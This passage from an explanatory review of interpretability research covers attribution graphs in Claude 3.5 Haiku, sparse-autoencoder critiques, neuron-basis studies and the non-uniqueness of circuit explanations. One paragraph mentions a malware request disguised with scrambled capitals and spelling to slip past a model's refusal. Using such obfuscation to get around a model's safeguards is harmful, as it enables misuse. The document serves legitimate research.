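In a simple example, a feature that promotes the word *Austin* has an input of 6, with 3 from a Texas feature, 2 from a feature that promotes capitals, and 1 from an error term. The Texas feature has an input of 5, with 4 from a Dallas feature and 1 from an error term. To prune the graph, researchers convert each node's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, then multiply the shares along each path. The Texas feature supplies 3/6 of the Austin feature's input, and the Dallas feature supplies 4/5 of the Texas feature's input, so the Dallas feature's influence on the Austin feature is 4/5 × 3/6 = 0.4. The error terms have an influence of 1/6 + 1/5 × 3/6, or about 0.27, and nobody knows what that part represents. If S is the matrix of all the shares, S + S² + S³ + … gives the total influence over paths of every length.

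Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and an experienced researcher reportedly needs about two hours to read one.

Step 3 makes the corrected substitute reproduce the original model's output exactly on that prompt. Because this match is guaranteed, it is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way, and that evidence has to come from step 7.

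### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of Dallas's state

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is* with *Austin*. It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

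The graph contained both routes. On one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote *Austin*. On the other, the Dallas features promoted *Austin* directly.

Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited groups of features in the original model by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left the features that promote capitals largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model answer with words that were not capitals.

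Their most informative test replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered *Sacramento*. As in an interchange intervention, the two-step explanation predicts a particular wrong answer, which a direct link from Dallas to Austin could not produce.

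Some agreement between the graph and the experiment doesn't count as support, because the researchers held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which forced direct effects on features before that layer to match the graph. They regard the effects on the model's output as the most important check. The edits were also strong. A transcoder feature is never negative when the model runs normally, and some of the other swaps, in which the replacement was not a US state, needed even larger changes. The experiment therefore establishes that the model has a usable route through a representation of the state, but it provides less evidence about how much of the ordinary answer comes through that route and how much through the shortcut.

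Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases because the method worked on them, and they describe these cases as existence proofs and a biased sample.

### What the graphs leave out

Without the error terms and the frozen attention, the substitute model is much less accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the full substitute for the 18-layer model on varied text, its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy ones. The figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which the reconstruction errors were larger.

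The corrected substitute can also respond differently from the original model to an edit. One layer after an edit, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Agreement was better for individual connections. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing experiments but can't replace them.

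Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they leave out the main step in some computations. Given the text *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*, an induction head predicts *Sally* because it attends to the word that followed the earlier *Aunt*. The graph shows only that *Sally* appeared earlier and that the model repeated it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer *B* to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

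Error terms can hide just as much. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Unusual prompts like this one are hard for a transcoder trained on ordinary text, and people trying to misuse a model have reason to write them.

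By default, the graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents an answer, explaining it may require knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a researcher would have to guess in advance which inactive features to include.

Cross-layer transcoders can also shorten the computation. For the prompt *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*, a graph built with one transcoder per layer had a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in layer 1. The simpler graph is easier to read, and a sparsity penalty favors it whether or not it is right. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model passes information back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features over several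 layers.

### Repeating the experiment in open models

Outside researchers don't have access to Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so they have tested the method on models whose weights are public. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lists several groups that have re-implemented attribution graphs, including the developers of a library for models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training for Llama, the larger model, took 17 hours on eight H100 chips. They report that about 80% of the influence from input to output passed through features, by measures similar to Anthropic's, though their graphs still hold attention patterns fixed.

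In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) repeated the Dallas experiment in Gemma-2-2B on a much larger scale. Their program runs each feature on a few related prompts, such as *A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas*, and labels it by where it responds. It then groups features with the same role and name. In the Dallas graph, it sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, whereas a person had picked out 21 features in five groups.

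They then tried to turn every state's question into every other state's by inhibiting the original state's features and amplifying the other's. For comparison, they repeated each swap with the same number of random features from the same layers. The table also includes three domains with the same two-step structure, such as going from a character to a book to its author.

| Domain | Swaps tried | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
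|---|---|---|---|
| US cities and state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Characters and authors | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products and company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings and painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

This is strong evidence that the labels identify features that matter for these questions, because random features at the same depth almost never worked. Features chosen for high influence in the graph, regardless of label, redirected only 4.2% of the state swaps. Birardi and Paulo also let attention change in response, which is a harder test than Anthropic's.

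The 72.8% success rate is the share of pairs for which at least one edit worked. For each pair, the program tried changing the city, state and capital features separately and in every combination, searched for an effective strength when the default failed, and counted the best result. The random features got the same treatment, so the comparison is fair. Changing all three groups together was the best option in only 15% of cases, so many successful edits worked without following the whole route from city to state to capital. The default amplification was also twentyfold. The success rate dropped to 18.9% for paintings, which shows that results can depend heavily on the domain even when the questions have the same logical form.

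### Does a model plan its rhymes?

The other well-known result from Claude 3.5 Haiku concerns planning. Asked to continue a couplet that begins *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*, the model wrote *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. Lindsey and colleagues found features for *rabbit* and *habit* active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing the *rabbit* features at the line break led the model towards *habit* and changed the words before the rhyme to fit. Steering these features had an effect only at the line break. In a sample of 25 other poems, activating features for *rabbit* or *green* made the model end its line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

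The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan.

A later paper, *Where's the Plan?* (2026), distinguishes two standards of evidence for planning. An activation is compatible with planning if a probe can decode the eventual rhyme from it much better than from activations at other positions. It is a causally active planning site only if replacing it with the activation from a run with a different target rhyme redirects the output.

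In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set similar conditions for rhyme planning. They use circuits of transcoder features to test whether a feature predicts the rhyming word before the model writes it, and whether the feature has a causal effect on that word. They conclude that this kind of planning appears as models get larger.

Size cannot be the only factor, because models of similar size differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words rhyming with *night* and on the line break after the first line, where steering can change the rhyme. It is inactive on the break after the second line, where no rhyme is needed. A feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the same family of words but not on the line break. This difference in one feature is weak evidence that Llama doesn't plan, but it is a reason not to assume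 that all language models write couplets as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

Some of the doubts concern accuracy. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) pointed out that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report the rise in loss on a linear scale, which hid how large the damage was. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take the most computing power. In reply, Leo Gao broadly agreed. Neel Nanda thought the comparison with computing power was hard to calculate, and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

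Others doubt that the features are the units the model uses, since the dictionary's size affects which features appear. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word *during* but found no feature active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model produces *during*, and the features became narrower as the dictionary grew. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it is why attribution graphs need supernodes, which are groups of narrow features that a person has decided belong together. A different grouping could lead to a different explanation of the model's behavior.

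The sparsity penalty can also distort a feature's meaning. Suppose a model represents New York as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, "US city" and "New York". An SAE with one feature for each direction activates both, for a basic penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. It could instead learn one feature that points along the sum, which also reconstructs the activation perfectly but has a lower penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The general feature then doesn't activate on New York and comes to mean "US cities except New York", although the model treats New York like any other US city. Barez and colleagues list this problem, called feature absorption, among several known failures, along with duplicate features, features that never activate, and dictionaries that change when training starts from different random numbers.

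Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs can get similar reconstruction and automatic labelling scores on a trained model and on one with random weights. A random model has learned no concepts, so high scores can't show that the features belong to a learned mechanism.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built from SAE features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' messages than ordinary linear probes on the raw activations, particularly for kinds of message that the training data did not cover. The team said it would give SAE research a lower priority. The comparison tested detection of a known concept, for which researchers can collect labelled examples, so it doesn't show whether SAEs help to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for.

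### The return to neurons

If learned features have these faults, their advantage over neurons needs checking. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features in their models had clearly better interpretability scores than neurons, even when the researchers ignored each neuron's weak activations. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. They traced circuits directly through neurons, including one for the city, state and capital task. The two results are compatible, since a circuit can involve few neurons even if each neuron is harder to label than a feature.

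Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that the original evidence for superposition was a mistake. That paper described a car feature being spread across a set of dog neurons, apparently so that later layers could extract it again. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but changing the architecture while keeping the same model size and training data made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated ones.

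Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in many current models can take negative as well as positive values, so the audit counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparently unrelated responses had developed from an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

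These percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. Cammarata says so, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The offshoot explanation also makes the account harder to disprove, because a reader with enough ingenuity can link many pairs of topics. The audit would be more convincing if the raters had also judged random mixtures of neurons without knowing which were which.

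A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports more controlled tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, including a comparison with random directions. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

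*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking program *John the Ripper* and for John the evangelist, author of the fourth Gospel, and its output promotes *John*. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name. Shone, who worked through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Dunlap, of Anthropic, read neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, described in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

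Because the test only covers concepts contributed "at once", a neuron that contributed one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others could pass it and still be polysemantic in the older sense. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Evidence from image models is also mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the directions along which activations vary most gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata's account suggests that AlexNet's old architecture might explain this result. Either way, AlexNet is weak evidence about a 2026 language model.

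### A good description is not yet a sufficient cause

The neuron studies mainly show that a short text can predict when a neuron fires or what it promotes. To explain a behaviour, the described parts must also be causally sufficient, so the model should still behave the same way if a researcher keeps only those parts or replaces them with what their descriptions predict.

Tigges and colleagues come closest to testing this. They ablated a neuron, then put back activations that a model had simulated, token by token, from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the damage that their procedure could have repaired. The result applies to strong activations of individual neurons. It doesn't show what would happen if simulated values replaced thousands of neurons in every layer, where small errors would carry into later layers. The transcoder experiments give reason for caution, because the reconstructions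 were accurate at each layer but the full substitute agreed with the original model on only half of the prompts.

The loss figure, a rise of 2.9%, has a similar limitation. By Bushnaq's reasoning, even a small rise in a good model's loss can correspond to a large amount of training. An average over ordinary text may also hide serious damage to rare behaviours, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

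Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret each one. But interpreting them individually does not show how they combine or which of them could fail without changing the answer. Interactions and backups are as much of a problem for circuits of neurons as for circuits of attention heads.

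In practical tests, neurons have a modest advantage in convenience. In Part 2 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without training a dictionary or collecting labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness Google DeepMind had also found in SAE features. Steering with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods. As with patches that open a dormant pathway, successful steering does not show that the model normally relies on the steered neurons.

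## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

Researchers have traced the state-capital task through transcoder features in one study and through neurons in another, and both accounts have some causal support. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets the stated criteria. If several incompatible explanations meet the criteria, meeting them does not show that an explanation describes how the model works.

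*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formal version. Let e be a candidate explanation, q a question about the model, such as what happens after a certain patch, and D a measure of error. Then

L(e) = average over q of D(the model's true answer to q, the answer e predicts)

and the task is identifiable if exactly one e has the lowest L, ignoring harmless differences such as relabelling. The result depends on which questions the researcher asks and which kinds of explanation she allows, as well as on the network.

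### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so it has far too many subsets of edges to check. Méloux and colleagues instead trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It learned XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then searched for explanations in both of the usual ways, starting from a circuit and starting from an algorithm.

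1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, with everything else deleted, and kept those that made no errors on the validation data. There were 85 of these perfect circuits.
2. Within each perfect circuit, they worked forward layer by layer and looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 complete sets of valid labels, which makes 45,543 in all.
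3. They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate variables. They found 159 mappings that passed every interchange intervention, after leaving out any mapping contained in a larger one. Both algorithms had perfect mappings.

A circuit with 24 valid interpretations, from another network trained on XOR, shows where the multiple labels come from. In its first hidden layer, one neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are 1. The neuron computes "not both" if we count it as "on" above −0.003, and "neither" if we count it as on above 0.321. The second neuron can also be read in both ways. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the explanation works with either neuron as "not both" and the other as "neither". Twelve of the 24 interpretations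 use each assignment.

This ambiguity is real under the search's rules, which allowed only two-valued gates. Without that restriction, a researcher might describe both neurons as tracking how many inputs are 1, which covers both readings.

Other interpretations of the same circuit differ even less. Two of them differ only in whether the output neuron uses both of its inputs or only one. They match on every XOR input because the combination of values that would distinguish them never occurs when the network runs normally. An experimenter could force that combination to see which is right. The total of 45,543 therefore includes many explanations that further interventions might eliminate.

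When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit route and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm route. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because in this experiment the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not reduce the candidates to one.

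Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. With the hidden layers fixed at three neurons, the number of explanations per task fell as the number of logic gates learned at once increased to four, then showed no clear change. These opposing effects make it hard to extrapolate to language models, which have far more components but also learn far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they searched only its last few layers, which were about as small as the XOR network.

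### Running one analysis in 15,840 ways

Researchers can repeat an analysis of a language model with different reasonable settings and see whether the conclusion changes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The motivation was the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's "general logic". If a provider files a circuit as part of that account, a second competent analyst with the same system and tool should reach a compatible result.

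Mahale varied seven choices:

- the objective used to discover the circuit
- the type of ablation
- the corrupted prompts
- the evaluation metric
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the version of the prompt
- the random seed, which selects the sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. One discovery objective crashed in the software library, leaving 15,840 combinations of options, or specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold. Comprehensiveness was the metric in 52% of those 7,561, but it would have been the metric in only a quarter of the sample if every specification had worked.

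A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is, such as "early layers, distributed". Mahale then calculated how often two specifications lead to different claims. If N is the number of specifications and n_c the number that give claim c,

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If six of ten analysts say "early layers" and four say "late layers", the flip rate is 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 53%. In the study it was 73.2%. Mahale also measured the overlap between circuits, meaning the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 4%, which is low, though for circuits of 200 edges it would still be more than ten times the overlap expected by chance.

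The two most common claims were "early layers, distributed", at 41.1%, and "late layers, sparse", at 28.5%. Mahale regards them as contradictory, but they may describe different parts of one mechanism, because Wang and colleagues' circuit runs from the first layers to the last few. The circuits in Mahale's study ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a method that keeps only ten edges may well keep the late ones that act directly on the output.

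Mahale's controls confirm that size accounts for much of the disagreement:

| Pairs compared | Share with different claims |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, claim names only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, claim names only the layers | 38.2% |

At a fixed size, circuit discovery on average gives more consistent claims than drawing edges at random, but about 27% of pairs still disagree about which layers matter most. With the full claim, the disagreement rate was zero for circuits of 5,000 edges or more and between 34% and 58% at every smaller size. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits were more consistent than discovered ones, because a random set that large touches nearly every component and almost always produces the same claim.

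Mahale proposes a test under which such evidence is fit to file only if the most common claim accounts for at least a share 1 − α of the specifications, where α is the tolerated level of disagreement. Even with α at 20%, the evidence failed, because the most common claim accounted for 41.1% of the specifications and needed 80%. A much simpler claim, meant for a person affected by a decision and with only two possible values, reached 72.9% and also failed. The test is not part of the Act. It also measures agreement, not accuracy, so a method that always answered "early layers" would pass even if that answer were wrong.

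All of these results come from one small model and one task. When Mahale published them in August 2026, a replication on Pythia-160M was registered but had not begun.

### Changing only the prompts

Mahale changed many settings at once, whereas Méloux and colleagues separated the sources of variation in their study of circuit discovery as statistical estimation. They first patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly and found that an edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the instability therefore comes from real differences between prompts, and the approximation adds more.

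They then repeated the whole discovery procedure on altered datasets and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped, averaging across three tasks and three models.

| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits |
|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 |
| Generating new datasets of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 |

Resampling the same prompts with replacement gives less stable circuits than writing new ones. This is because a resample repeats some prompts and typically leaves out more than a third of the originals, so it acts like a smaller dataset. The two versions of Llama-3.2-1B gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small, which is discouraging for work on larger models.

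The choice of settings could matter even more. For one task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the overlap between one version's circuit and the most typical circuit was only 0.086. But some of these comparisons involve poor explanations. On the indirect-object task, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. If two circuits both fail to reproduce the behaviour, the differences between them are weak evidence about whether a good explanation would be unique.

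Méloux and colleagues note that noise from a small sample can make circuits unstable even when only one explanation is right. More data would fix that, but it would not help if several explanations fit equally well. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. *Certified Circuits* (2026) goes further by seeking guarantees that a circuit will remain stable when the dataset used to find it changes.

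### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Low overlap matters less if the circuits do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task, in which the model has to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

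The results suggest that the model uses the same computation for all word-frequency bands, even though the circuits for rare words were larger and circuits for different bands contained different edges. Edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between bands also supported this view.

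A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. The same procedure detected the difference in the six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components. It could still have missed advantages of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and it did not examine individual features or token positions.

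They also found a flaw in a common way of testing circuits. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Mahale argues that this reply fails for the circuits in the 15,840-specification study because they behave differently. Two of them matched on whether they got the answer right for 60% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.015. However, accuracy ranged from about 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and two circuits that are close to guessing can't be expected to agree. Raw agreement reached 92% at the most accurate sizes, though kappa remained low because the circuits made their few mistakes on different sentences. The two studies are compatible because Makou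 and colleagues mostly compared circuits that worked, while Mahale's total includes many that did not.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two interpretations are equivalent without first naming the algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is close to 1 if the activations resemble both about equally.

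They tried the method on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Scores were high when both networks used the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But the method needs a circuit as input, so a mistake about which components are irrelevant would affect the score.

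### Searching for alternatives on purpose

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that differed as much as possible. They trained a program to choose edges in GPT-2 small that could do the indirect-object task with every other edge set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name over the wrong one every time. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either one. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

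Repeating the search produced 20 circuits for the task, which had only 11 edges in common. Starting from those 11, Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit that was right 86.7% of the time.

That tiny circuit is a reason for caution about what the test measures. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. In the full model, this head suppresses the right name. In the circuit, no edge feeds the part of the head that determines where it attends, so it probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. The wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so the head would suppress the wrong name more. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by using L10H7 in a way that the full model does not.

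Chen and colleagues claim that their alternative circuits are present and active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads that respond only to damage. The circuits' accuracy in isolation can't establish that, because a trained search with tens of thousands of edges to choose from may assemble a working circuit from parts that the model uses for something else, much as a patch can open a dormant pathway. The evidence better supports their more modest conclusion that a discovered circuit can be meaningful and causally relevant without being the only mechanism for the task.

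Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from *Scar* to *Simba*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs. In three smaller models, Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each two-step question and gave them the activations they had on the first step alone, such as a question about who the main character of *The Lion King* is. This usually changed the model's preference to the intermediate answer, which in this example is *Simba*. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, which is few enough to be feasible in a language model.

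| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did so | Fewest neurons needed for the *Lion King* question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Across all the models, they existed for 13 of 15 questions where the original logit difference was below 4, but for only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. The neurons' effects roughly added up, which offers a simple explanation. When the model has only a slight preference, several different groups can each have a large enough total effect to reverse it. These groups may be interchangeable contributors to the same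 sum rather than rival mechanisms.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis reported brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar problem in AI, where a method returns a plausible explanation of a network known to contain no relevant mechanism.

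Its example is a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. A probe trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could predict better than chance whether a review was positive. The random network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence, and the probe could use that to make its predictions. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, as the comparison by Heap and colleagues showed.

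One remedy is to run the entire method on randomised copies of the network as well as on the trained one. If T measures how well the explanation fits and B is the number of random copies, the test calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if the trained network does better than all of them. In experiments with probes, the test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects look much smaller.

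Comparison with a fully randomised network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. A trained network might pass only because its word vectors are better, so a researcher may also want to randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained model. The choice of comparison matters for groups of neurons too. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while removing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held on new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals did almost nothing either. This replacement test, unlike the comparison with random neurons, showed that the neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign of information about any particular city.

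Causal abstraction has a more basic version of the problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. A perfect score then shows nothing about the network, because the translation alone can produce the match. Most researchers allow only linear translations, as distributed alignment search does. That makes the test informative again, but only on the assumption that the model stores its variables linearly.

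### Narrowing the choice

Better experiments can rule out some competing explanations. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series of posts on choosing between circuits, describes a toy network in which several circuits tied on the usual tests. Restoring any of them brought the behaviour back, and corrupting any of them destroyed it. The next experiment patched everything *outside* each circuit. If a circuit is good, patching the rest of the network should neither restore the behaviour nor disrupt it. One set of neurons scored highest on both tests, although different sets of connections among those neurons remained tied.

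A stricter definition of success can also make separate searches of larger models find more similar circuits. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required only that circuits choose the right name, the lowest overlap between two runs was 6.4%. It rose to 34% when they required circuits to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. Fewer circuits can meet this stricter requirement, but some of the added overlap may come from edges that have nothing to do with choosing a name.

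This agrees with a general point in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, asking more questions can't enlarge the set of perfect explanations, but it may not narrow it to one. If a network has two interchangeable routes to the same answer, a preference for simpler explanations gives no basis for choosing between them.

Some researchers doubt that an explanation needs to be unique. On this pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss without fully endorsing, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to change a model's answer to a known question can use any subset of neurons that works.

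The physics comparison holds only while the rival explanations make the same predictions. Like the two refusal mechanisms that Mueller and colleagues describe, rivals can fit every test prompt and still disagree about untested prompts, which are usually the ones that matter for safety. A researcher who can't rule out all the rivals can still check whether they disagree on the inputs she cares about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the surviving explanations, as a statistician reports a confidence interval, instead of only the one the search happened to find.

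## Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can check whether an explanation of an ordinary language model predicts the effects of interventions, but they can't compare it with the algorithm the model learned, because that algorithm is unknown. Even the indirect-object circuit, a common reference for new discovery methods, is a hypothesis with known gaps. To measure how often a method is right, researchers need models deliberately built to use a known algorithm.

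### Compiling a program into a transformer

The most direct approach is to write the algorithm first and then calculate weights that carry it out. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that calculates these weights from programs written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations on a single position become MLP layers, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

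One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. On the input *x a c x*, the compiled model takes two steps:

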